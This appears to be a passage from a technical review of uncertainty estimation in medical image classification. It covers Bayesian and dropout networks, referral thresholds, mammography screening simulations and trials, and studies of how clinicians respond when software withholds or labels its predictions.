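*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger and colleagues, 2023) compared many ways of scoring confidence, including Monte Carlo dropout, under several kinds of image change. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall, but most of the images were not medical.

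Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested confidence scores on four biomedical tasks in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. None of the scores, including softmax confidence, reliably prevented silent failures, which are wrong answers given without warning.

*Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift and label noise* (Mehrtens and colleagues, 2023) compares deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of an image. The tests used tissue slides from different hospitals and deliberately corrupted labels. Ensembles generally gave better uncertainty estimates and were less affected by the change of hospital and the corrupted labels, while the other methods brought no consistent gain. Rejecting the most uncertain images improved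 accuracy with every method, even on slides from unfamiliar hospitals. An improvement after referral in studies like Thiagarajan's therefore does not distinguish a Bayesian network from other methods.

Researchers developed benchmarks on retinal photographs to correct a habit of testing Bayesian methods on small problems. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) has each method diagnose the photographs and refer those with the most uncertain diagnoses to an expert. It concludes that researchers who rely on UCI, a repository of mostly small datasets, tend to favour Bayesian methods that are unsuitable for large applications. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) extends this approach to several tasks, measures reliability as well as accuracy, and includes non-Bayesian methods for comparison.

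The choice of measure can also decide which method wins. Suppose that two networks each classify 100 images and refer their 20 least confident answers:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 100 images | 10 | 20 |
| Errors among the 20 referred | 4 | 12 |
| Share of errors caught | 40% | 60% |
| Errors left among the other 80 | 6 | 8 |

Network B ranks its own errors better, but a hospital would make fewer mistakes with network A. A network that loses accuracy when a developer converts it to a Bayesian one, as in the skin lesion study, can have the same problem as network B. A fair comparison reports how many errors remain when both networks refer the same number of cases.

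### Recognising unfamiliar images

Nolde and Lasowski first tried their method on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Given a letter F inside a circle, the deterministic version classified it as a 2 with high confidence. The Bayesian version gave a different class in every pass, so its average prediction was spread almost evenly over the digits. Supporters of Bayesian networks promise this behaviour, but a letter is far easier to tell from a digit than one lung disease from another.

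Xu and colleagues set a harder test. They trained a Bayesian network to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal chest X-rays. They then added 8,500 X-rays showing five kinds of problem that it had not seen in training, such as a collapsed lung, and measured how well various scores separated the new X-rays from 8,483 familiar ones:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence, extra loss | 71.1% |
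| Predictive entropy, extra loss | 71.1% |
| Confidence, extra loss and two temperatures | 73.9% |
| Predictive entropy, extra loss and two temperatures | 74.2% |
| Distance from the training images inside the network, six variants | 59.0% to 65.0% |

The entropy of the prediction averaged over 80 passes was no better at detecting unfamiliar disease than the confidence of that same prediction. Both did better than the distance scores, but the study included no deterministic network or ensemble for comparison, so it does not show whether the Bayesian weights helped.

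The sources of the images also complicate the result. The normal X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, the pneumonia cases from two other collections and the COVID-19 cases from a fourth. A network could classify many of these images by the style of their source instead of by signs of disease. The unfamiliar X-rays also came from ChestX-ray14, so a network that had learned this shortcut would tend to call them normal with high confidence. The shortcut would make the test on unfamiliar images harder than it would be in a hospital, and the 97% accuracy on familiar images easier to reach.

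Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, found that what a network learns to classify can matter more than how it estimates uncertainty. The main task was to identify which of four body parts a fetal ultrasound image shows. Three other tasks used information stored with the image: the scanner model, the type of image and the mother's weight group. They trained 160 networks, one for each combination of four tasks, eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds. The methods included plain softmax entropy, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and a low-computation form of ensemble in which several final layers share one network.

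Every method lost accuracy on images from another hospital, and lost more on images from African clinics with less advanced scanners. With almost every uncertainty method, networks that had learned to identify the scanner were the best at recognising both sets as unfamiliar, which makes sense because telling scanners apart requires attention to texture and noise. Networks that had learned anatomy were by far the best at recognising images of other parts of the body from the original hospital as unfamiliar.

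Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide which images the anatomy classifier should leave unclassified. Here the order reversed, and uncertainty from the anatomy networks generally gave higher accuracy on the images it did classify than uncertainty from the scanner networks, even on images from unfamiliar scanners.

For example, suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 100 scans from a new machine. A perfect detector of new machines would refer all 100 to a doctor, including the 95 the classifier would have got right. A detector that recognised the five scans the classifier gets wrong would refer only those. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its purpose. A hospital that wants an alarm when its scanners change should test how well the method recognises unfamiliar images, and one that wants doctors to see the doubtful cases should test how many errors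 remain after referral. In the medical studies described here, Bayesian methods did not consistently do better than ordinary networks on either test.

### What the extra computation costs

The heart study gives running times for networks that differ in little but their weights. The Bayesian network needed 6.5 seconds for each training epoch, partly because it drew three sets of weights at every step, and the deterministic one needed about one second. Each Bayesian pass over one image took 9.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.9 for the others, and the researchers used 100 passes. The table applies these times to their 125 epochs of training and to a patient with 23 images. The last row is an estimate for a method that they did not test:

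| Network | Training | Classifying one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2 minutes | 0.04 seconds |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 100 passes | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Bayesian, 100 passes | 14 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Ensemble of five deterministic networks | 10 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

An ensemble of five would have taken less computation than the Bayesian network both to train and to use. Which approach takes less depends on the size of the network and the number of passes. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that their Bayesian CNN with the random slope needed twice as much computation per training epoch as VGG-16, although it had about 120 times fewer parameters. For a single patient, even 22 seconds is short compared with the time a doctor needs to read a scan. The greater burden is on the developer, who may have to search for better training settings and adjust the loss and the priors,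 as Nolde and Lasowski did, and still end up with a less accurate network.

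## Sending uncertain images to clinicians: simulations and screening programmes

An uncertainty score affects patients only if it is used to decide what happens to their images. In selective prediction, the network classifies images that score below a threshold and sends the rest to clinicians. Developers choose a score, such as the spread of predictions across dropout passes, and set the threshold on one group of patients. They then apply it unchanged to a second group and count the network's errors on the images it kept, the number of images sent to clinicians and, in screening, the number of people called back for further tests.

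The images used to set a threshold have to be separate from those used to test it, because choosing a good threshold requires knowing which diagnoses were wrong. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, criticise several earlier studies of tissue slides for using the same images for both. A threshold chosen that way suits those images but may not suit slides from another laboratory, where uncertainty scores often shift.

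### Fixing the threshold

Dolezal and colleagues trained networks to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two types of lung cancer that doctors manage differently. A slide is too large for a network to classify in one piece, so they cut each one into about a thousand square tiles, 0.3 millimetres wide. The network had dropout in two layers near the end, and it classified every tile 30 times. The average of the 30 outputs was the tile's prediction, and their standard deviation was its uncertainty. The rule then worked as follows:

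1. Discard every tile whose uncertainty is above a tile threshold.
2. Average the predictions of the remaining tiles to get the slide's diagnosis.
3. Average the uncertainties of the same tiles to get the slide's uncertainty.
4. Withhold the diagnosis if that figure is above a slide threshold.

They chose both thresholds with Youden's index, which treats uncertainty as a test for wrong predictions:

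$$J(t) = \text{share of wrong predictions above } t \;+\; \text{share of right predictions below } t \;-\; 1$$

Take a network that classified 100 slides and got 10 wrong:

| Threshold | Wrong slides referred | Right slides referred | J | Errors left with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 0.36 | 6 |

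The index is highest at 0.10, so 26 slides go to a pathologist and two errors remain among the other 74. Catching one more error raises $J$ by 1/10 and one more needless referral lowers it by 1/90, so the index counts a missed error as nine times as bad as a needless referral. For a network that is wrong 1% of the time, the ratio would be 99. The ratio depends on the network's accuracy and takes no account of the harm of a wrong diagnosis or the cost of a pathologist's time.

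Other researchers set the number of referrals instead. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* (2024) placed its thresholds at the 90th and 95th percentiles, using 883 lung nodules from a Danish screening trial. A hospital can use a percentile threshold to estimate its workload if its patients resemble those in the trial, but the threshold doesn't limit the number of errors.

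Dolezal and colleagues chose the thresholds without using the test slides. They divided the training slides into five parts and found the best thresholds on each part with a network trained on the other four. They kept the lowest of the five tile thresholds and the highest of the five slide thresholds.

### Lung cancer slides from other institutions

The final training set had 941 slides, one per patient, from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The researchers then applied the fixed thresholds to 416 patients from CPTAC, a collection from several institutions, and to 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic:

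| Test set | Ordinary network, all patients | Dropout network, confident diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | 85.3% accuracy, AUC 0.93 | 97.5% accuracy, AUC 0.99 |
| Mayo Clinic | 94.1% accuracy, AUC 0.98 | 100% accuracy, AUC 1.00 |

The two columns cover different patients, because the dropout network gave no confident diagnosis for roughly a quarter of cases. If it withheld a quarter of the CPTAC diagnoses, it would have made about 8 errors on 312 patients, while the ordinary network made about 61 on all 416. On the low-confidence patients, even the best network had an AUC of only 0.75, so the rule picked out the hard cases. The comparison doesn't show what dropout contributed, because the ordinary network could not refer its own least confident quarter. The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic comes from fewer than 180 patients. A network with a true error rate of 0.5% would have about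 a 40% chance of making no errors on that many.

The thresholds also worked fairly well on cancers of other organs. The ordinary network misclassified about 580 of 2,456 adenocarcinomas from organs such as the breast and colon. The dropout network gave confident diagnoses for 1,458 of them and got about 70 wrong. The thresholds helped much less with squamous cancers. The ordinary network made only about 10 errors on 700 slides, and the thresholds reduced that number to one by withholding 238 diagnoses.

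A harder test used 4,015 slides of tumours that belonged to neither type, so any diagnosis would be wrong. The network withheld a diagnosis for 78.5% of the slides but gave a confident one for the other 862. The threshold only partly protects against slides that should not have reached the network, so a laboratory would still need a separate check on what it scans.

Dolezal and colleagues also built artificial slides from tiles that looked halfway between the two cancers, gave these slides random labels and mixed them with real slides. The networks made confident predictions for at most 0.8% of the artificial slides, compared with 71% to 93% of the real ones. The uncertainty about the artificial slides is aleatoric by construction, but the spread between dropout passes, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, detected it very well. This mismatch doesn't matter for a referral rule,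 since a pathologist can order extra stains for an ambiguous tumour.

The rule stopped helping when one type of cancer was ten times as common as the other. Dolezal and colleagues can't tell whether the imbalance or the small number of slides caused this, since the rarer type had only 26 slides in the largest of these experiments. In breast screening, cases without cancer outnumber cases with cancer by about a hundred to one.

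### A referral rule for 41,469 Dutch mammograms

In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center simulated a programme in which software decides some examinations alone. They used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, made in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). They split the women into two equal groups, chose the thresholds on one and tested them on the other.

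*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes software in which one network marks suspicious regions and a second estimates how likely each region is to be malignant. The software combines the results into a score from 1 to 100 for the examination. The uncertainty estimate covers only the second network. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. Otherwise, the software recalls the woman only if her score is above a second threshold. The researchers looked for the pair of thresholds that left the fewest examinations to radiologists without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading.

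| | Double reading | Uncertain cases to radiologists | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 52.8 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 | about the same, by design |

With the referral rule, 38% of examinations needed no radiologist. Without it, the software would have had to recall more than twice as many women to find as many cancers. The difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 is about two women in the test group. *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*, from the American Journal of Managed Care, gives a 95% interval of 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000 for the rule's detection rate. The comparison is more precise than that interval suggests because both strategies covered the same women, but the number of cancers is still small.

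The uncertainty score separated easier examinations from harder ones. The software's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it scored as certain and 0.87 on the others. In the certain group, it found 85.4% of cancers, while two radiologists with the same false-alarm rate found 88.9%. The difference was not significant, but this group contained fewer than 80 cancers, so the 3.5-point gap represents about three women.

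Verboom told the news site AuntMinnie that radiologists also did worse on the examinations that the software rated uncertain (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). In the published figures, two radiologists found 72.3% of all cancers and 88.9% of those in the certain group, which held about 41% of the cancers. This implies that they found only about 61% of the cancers in the uncertain group. The rule sends radiologists the mammograms on which they miss the most cancers. Those women would be no worse off, because they would get the same two readings as today, but the rule doesn't help them either.

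Younger women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, were more likely to be in the uncertain group. The women who would lose both human readings would therefore tend to have less dense breasts. Tumour size and cancer type did not clearly differ between the groups.

The software would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom explains in an AJMC interview, *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), that these are part of the usual number of recalls, not additional ones. Verboom would prefer a radiologist to review them, partly so that someone can explain the decision to the woman. The 19% amounts to about 4.5 women per 1,000, so reviewing them would reduce the saving only slightly, from 38.1% of examinations to about 37.7%.

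The rule would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found. The woman was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, which showed as calcium deposits. One radiologist had rated the breast normal and the other suspicious, and she was recalled only after arbitration.

All the mammograms came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The test group therefore included new women but no new conditions, so this was a weaker test of the thresholds than the one on lung slides. The retinal classifier described in the first section met its target accuracy on familiar photographs but not on outside collections, and a mammogram rule could also miss its target after a change of scanner.

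### Whether the mammogram score is Bayesian

The researchers tried eight uncertainty scores, some computed from repeated passes with Monte Carlo dropout and others directly from the predicted probability. The best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. Their pilot study, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024), ran a network repeatedly while skipping random layers, a form of Monte Carlo dropout, and compared the variance of the outputs with the entropy of their average. The mean in the 2025 score is probably also taken over repeated passes, which would make the score Bayesian in the same approximate sense as dropout.

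The choice of uncertainty score makes little difference. In the pilot, the network detected 96.9% of the malignant regions in the half with the lowest uncertainty when the researchers ranked regions by variance, and 97.1% when they ranked them by entropy. In the 2025 study, scores that needed less computation did at least as well as the more elaborate ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found a similarly small gain on endoscopy images. After a change in image resolution, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.786 for the entropy of an ensemble and 0.779 for one network's confidence.

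With two outcomes, the entropy of the averaged prediction depends only on the average probability, so the rule is close to setting two cut-offs on that probability. The software dismisses low probabilities, recalls high ones and leaves the middle to radiologists. The RSNA release gives the entropies for three women with cancer as 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98. Measured in bits, these correspond to probabilities of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 for the most suspicious region. The rule would have missed the first cancer because it counted a region with a 14% estimated chance of malignancy as "certain". In this study, "certain" means only that the entropy fell below a threshold chosen to save work.

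Entropy is also highest at a probability of 0.5, which is rarely the threshold for a medical decision. If a screening programme had well-calibrated probabilities and recalled women above a 3% risk, the hardest case would be a woman at exactly 3%. Her entropy would be 0.19 bits, so the software would handle her case alone. A woman at 40% would have an entropy of 0.97 bits and go to two radiologists, although she should obviously be recalled. The Dutch software avoids this problem because its probabilities don't match real screening risks. Working alone, it would not have recalled the woman at 0.42, so its cut-off is far higher than 3%. A developer who corrected the calibration would have to replace entropy with distance from the recall threshold.

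The study also compared its rule with a simpler one, in which the software dismissed the examinations with the lowest scores and sent the rest to radiologists. Matching double reading with that rule still required radiologists to read 91.1% of the examinations. Part of the difference may arise because the simpler rule cannot recall anyone, whereas the uncertainty rule can make up for a cancer it dismisses by recalling a woman whose cancer the radiologists overlooked. A fairer control would let the software both dismiss and recall using one ordinary score.

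### Who is more likely to be right

Referring an uncertain image reduces errors only if the clinician is more likely than the network to be right about it. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, uses past patients' network scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses to learn in which score ranges the network has been more reliable than the clinicians. It refers only images that score outside those ranges. If radiologists were right about 60% of the mammograms scored near 0.5 and the network about 62%, CoDoC would leave them to the network, whereas a rule based only on uncertainty would refer them all.

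On records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with no more missed cancers, and reduced the radiologists' work by 66%. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial systems the researchers tried. The method works with any network that outputs a score, Bayesian or not. But it has to learn how the network compares with a particular group of clinicians, so a hospital with more or less experienced readers may need different score ranges.

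Radiologists can also refer uncertain cases to software. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues tested this in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026). Four radiologists with two to five years' experience in mammography each read 300 cases, a fifth of them cancers, and could mark a breast as "incomplete assessment" or "probably benign" when they were in doubt. In one arrangement, the software decided those cases. In another, called the union, the more severe of the radiologist's and the software's assessments counted. The AUC rose from 83.0% for the radiologists alone to 88.4% with the union.

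The study concerns the radiologist's uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether a network's own uncertainty is reliable. The test also left out the cases that expert radiologists had originally rated "probably benign", which are among the most ambiguous in practice. If the same mammograms tend to be difficult for both software and radiologists, as the Dutch results suggest, the software will often be uncertain about the doubtful cases that radiologists pass to it.

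### Referring one finding at a time

A chest X-ray can show several diseases, and a network may be sure about one but not another. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Scientific Reports study in which a network decides separately whether to refer each finding. A DenseNet-121 calculates an entropy for each of four diseases and withholds its answer where the entropy exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at a percentile, either for all diseases together or for each one. On ChestX-ray14, answering 70% of the questions improved balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points and reduced balanced error by 25% to 36%.

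Those two ranges imply a balanced error of roughly 25% to 28% before referral and still about 16% to 21% afterwards. The improvement also held when the researchers trained on one collection of X-rays and tested on another, including the large collections MIMIC-CXR and PadChest.

The saving in radiologists' time may be much smaller than 70%. If the network refers 30% of the answers for each of four diseases, and the referrals are independent, the chance that it answers all four questions about an X-ray is $0.7^4$, or 24%. A radiologist would then have to open the other 76% of X-rays. In practice, the network probably refers several answers about the same difficult X-ray, so a radiologist would have to open fewer than 76%. A hospital needs to know the share of X-rays that require no human reading, which can't be calculated from the coverage for each disease alone.

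### AI triage in working screening programmes

Screening programmes already use AI to sort mammograms, but mostly by cancer risk rather than uncertainty. The largest study of routine use is PRAIM (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025), which covered 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. The software marked mammograms that it rated as clearly normal, and warned radiologists when they had dismissed one that it rated as highly suspicious. It left the examinations in between unlabelled.

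The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. Of the women recalled, 17.9% had cancer with the software and 14.9% without it.

PRAIM gives qualified support to the idea of limiting software to cases with extreme scores. The radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the two groups of examinations may have differed. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the readers and for the software's own rating of each mammogram, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Two radiologists also still read every examination, so the study can't show how many cancers a programme would miss if nobody read the mammograms the software marked normal. It also can't separate the effect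 of the "normal" labels from that of the warnings.

A randomised trial avoids the first problem. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software's risk score decided how many radiologists read each mammogram, and about 90% went to one radiologist instead of two. The same review reports that this arrangement detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.1 for standard double reading, with the same share of false alarms (1.5%) and 44% less reading work. Random assignment makes it likely that the arrangement caused the difference. But a radiologist read even the mammograms with the lowest risk scores, so this trial doesn't test decisions by software alone either.

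Screening programmes in Stockholm and Copenhagen have switched to single reading, replacing two radiologists with one who has access to AI, according to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*. The Dutch programme was not using AI in August 2025, and a researcher quoted in AHDB's *AI Assessing Dutch Mammograms Better Than Radiologists* blames computer systems that were not ready and a lack of funding.

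Proposals to remove the radiologist from some examinations rest on simulations. In RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography*, the arrangement that saved the most work let the software decide low-risk and high-risk cases and sent the moderate ones to radiologists, whose workload fell by 49.7%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, which found that sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found in screening. The Norwegian rule uses only the risk score, and neither proposal needs a Bayesian network.

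Ioannis Sechopoulos, one of the Dutch researchers, told Hall (2025), in *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent*, that they next plan to test their uncertainty rule in a prospective study of 84,000 women. Verboom hopes makers of commercial software will add an uncertainty measure to their products.

### The assumption behind the simulations

Simulations of referral assume that clinicians would read referred cases the same way they would without AI. For uncertain mammograms, the Dutch study used the decisions radiologists recorded between 2003 and 2018, when they read every examination and had no warning about any of them. CoDoC also used recorded opinions. The studies of lung slides and chest X-rays didn't include readers and measured only the network's accuracy on the images it didn't refer.

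Clinicians might read a selected set of images differently. The Dutch rule would remove many of the easier mammograms, so radiologists would face one difficult case after another. If they took longer over each, 38% fewer examinations would save less than 38% of their time. The study did not measure reading time. Radiologists might also tire sooner, or look harder because they knew that the software's prediction was uncertain. A rule that removes only low-risk examinations also raises the proportion of cancers in the set, and radiologists may recall women more readily when they expect to find more cancers. The Dutch rule would have hardly any such effect, since the uncertain examinations contained 8.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with about 9.1 across all examinations.

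Small changes in how well radiologists read the uncertain images would outweigh the differences that the Dutch simulation measured. For every 1,000 women screened, the uncertain group contains about 5.3 cancers, of which two radiologists found about 61%. If that share fell to 55%, the programme would find 0.3 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, which is three times the gap between the referral rule and double reading, and if it rose to 67%, the programme would find 0.3 more. We can't tell which is more likely from decisions that radiologists made before the software existed.

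## What clinicians do when they are shown the model's uncertainty

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether 259 clinicians in nine US states would judge a referred case as they would without AI, an assumption behind the referral simulations. About three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants. Their overall accuracy hardly changed when the software withheld an answer, but they made different mistakes.

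### When the software withholds its answer

The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in hospital patients. The condition often results from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and some patients have more than one of these. Each case included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician rated each cause from 0 to 100 and then decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the respective standard treatments. The software averaged the outputs of two models, a DenseNet-121 that used the X-ray and another that used the clinical data. It made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, and 75% were right.

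Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold by hand, not with an uncertainty score. They picked 28 to withhold, of which only about 10% were right, and always displayed the other 107, of which 91% were right. The hand-picked set included about 25 of the software's 35 errors and only about three correct predictions. No method in the earlier sections separates errors from correct predictions nearly as well. In the breast tissue study by Thiagarajan's group, the network was wrong on about 34% of the patches it referred, compared with 90% of the predictions withheld here. The experiment tests how people respond to a withheld answer, but it provides no evidence that a Bayesian network could choose the right answers to withhold.

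Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the hand-picked ones. Before starting, this second group had to confirm that a deferral expressed no opinion about the patient. The table covers only the hand-picked predictions:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions displayed | Predictions withheld |
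|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Treated, among patients who did not need it | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten percentage points, and withholding them recovered eight. But the whole recovery came from fewer false diagnoses. Clinicians missed 46% of the conditions when the software withheld its prediction, compared with 44% when it gave a wrong one and 39% when they had no AI. Relative to having no AI, missed diagnoses rose by 18% and missed treatments by 35% when the software withheld its prediction. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, so the evidence that withholding predictions leads to undertreatment is stronger than the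 evidence that it leads to underdiagnosis.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite having confirmed that deferral did not mean this. They may also have favoured the causes that had a score, because those came to mind more easily. If the screen gives heart failure a score of 85 and defers on pneumonia, a clinician may prescribe the diuretic and forget the antibiotic. This could affect any system that refers one finding at a time, such as the chest X-ray network in the previous section, but not a rule that refers a whole mammogram. They also suggest that deferral made cases seem harder and pushed clinicians into slow, analytical reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. The evidence for this is weak, because the average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point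 scale.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference between the first column and the others. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. All the cases were online descriptions of past patients, and the median clinician finished in about 20 minutes, without the pressure or consequences of real decisions.

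A real uncertainty score would also withhold many correct predictions, and those help clinicians. On the conditions that the software mostly got right, diagnostic accuracy was 80% without AI and 85% with it. Withholding a bad prediction therefore gained about eight points, and withholding a good one would lose about five. If a fraction $f$ of the withheld predictions are bad, deferral raises accuracy only when

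$$8f > 5(1-f), \quad\text{that is,}\quad f > \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.38$$

This is a rough guide, because it assumes that clinicians do as well after an unnecessary deferral as they do without AI. Still, 38% is a demanding target. The 34% in the breast tissue study would fall just short, and the target would be harder to reach with a more accurate network, because fewer of its predictions are wrong.

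### Automation bias when the software finds nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can also occur when the computer suggests nothing. If software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms misses a cancer, radiologists may search less carefully. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues tested this with experienced mammogram readers who had little practice with AI. The 60 mammograms included 14 on which the software had missed a cancer and 14 on which it had raised a false alarm.

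On the mammograms with a missed cancer, radiologists found 71% of the cancers without AI (about ten of 14) and 39% with it (between five and six). A possible reason is that, in eye tracking, the radiologists' eyes paused on the images 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it.

False alarms did less harm. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 39% with the software and 21% without it. Since radiologists cleared so few of these women without the software, the mammograms that misled it must also have looked suspicious to people. The study used one company's software and a mix of cases chosen to include many errors, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion but not how often they would get one in a clinic.

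An uncertainty warning could help with missed cancers if the software were highly uncertain about those women's images. Displaying the uncertainty might make things worse if the software were confidently wrong, as with the cancer that the Dutch referral rule would have missed, because a radiologist who reads "reliable, no cancer" has even less reason to keep searching than one who sees an unmarked image.

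### Labels for reliable and uncertain predictions

Kim, Bahl and colleagues tested such labels at the end of 2026, in a study of radiologists reading mammograms. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the study, which they presented at the RSNA conference. The software sorts examinations into three zones. The rule-in zone is for positive predictions that the software treats as reliable, and the rule-out zone is for negative ones. For examinations in the uncertain zone, it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

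| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of women with a negative reading who have no cancer. Specificity, AUC and the share of positive readings that were correct did not differ significantly. Hall's article does not report how many readers or cases there were, and its summary line gives the sensitivity as 93%, not 95%.

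A negative predictive value of 66.4% means that a third of the women whom unaided radiologists cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than a screening programme does. If $p$ is the share of women with cancer, then

$$\text{specificity} \times \frac{1-p}{p} = (1-\text{sensitivity}) \times \frac{\text{NPV}}{1-\text{NPV}}$$

For the unaided readers, the right-hand side is $0.383 \times 1.98$, or 0.76. With a specificity between 70% and 90%, about half the women must have had cancer. In the Dutch screening programme, about nine women in 1,000 had cancer. At that rate and a specificity of 80%, the negative predictive value would be 99.6% for unaided readers and 99.9% with the zones, so the difference of 28 percentage points would almost disappear. The gain in sensitivity would still matter, because it doesn't depend directly on how common cancer is. But radiologists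 may look at images differently if they expect cancer in half of them rather than in one of a hundred.

The same formula suggests that the zones did not lower specificity by adding false alarms. Its right-hand side is 0.88 for the radiologists who had the zones, higher than 0.76, and the share of women with cancer was presumably the same. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over readers. A 33-point rise in sensitivity with no loss of specificity should have raised the AUC clearly. The AUC did not differ significantly, which suggests that the study was small, and Bahl told Hall that larger ones are needed.

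Even so, these results are much better than those of Jabbour and colleagues, and the labels may explain part of the difference. In both experiments, the software left the uncertain cases to the clinician, but the three zones also showed radiologists which of the other predictions they could rely on. If almost all the predictions in the rule-in zone were correct, radiologists could find more cancers by accepting them. The benefit would depend on how reliable those predictions remain on another hospital's mammograms, and on the software putting few cancers in the rule-out zone.

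### Probabilities, frequencies and similar cases

Software can also display its uncertainty as a number and leave the decision to follow it to the user. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this on laypeople, because companies have developed apps with which people can check their own skin. In their online experiment, participants looked at photographs of 15 moles, three of them melanomas. They decided whether each was cancer, then saw the software's prediction and gave a final answer. Different groups saw different information about confidence:

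- no confidence at all
- the network's raw probability
- a probability that the researchers had calibrated after training
- the calibrated probability expressed as a frequency, for example that software would be right about eight of ten similar moles

The calibrated probability had no significant advantage over the raw one. The frequency format helped participants adjust how much they relied on the software, and it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a first opinion. The two calibrated formats carry the same information, so the difference in results comes from the presentation.

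The result doesn't show that calibration is unimportant, because the raw and calibrated probabilities were probably similar. On 50 test photographs, calibration lowered the network's ECE from 0.11 to 0.06. With so few images, much of the ECE can come from chance, so the true improvement is hard to measure. Calibration also matters when a probability is presented as a frequency, because telling people that software is right eight times in ten is false if it is right six times in ten.

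The software was wrong on only three of the 15 moles, so the findings about reliance on wrong advice come from only three photographs. The participants also preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer, so how much they relied on the software varied with their first answer. Cao and colleagues attribute this preference to the seriousness of the task. Doctors may have learned to weigh these two errors differently, so the findings may not apply to them.

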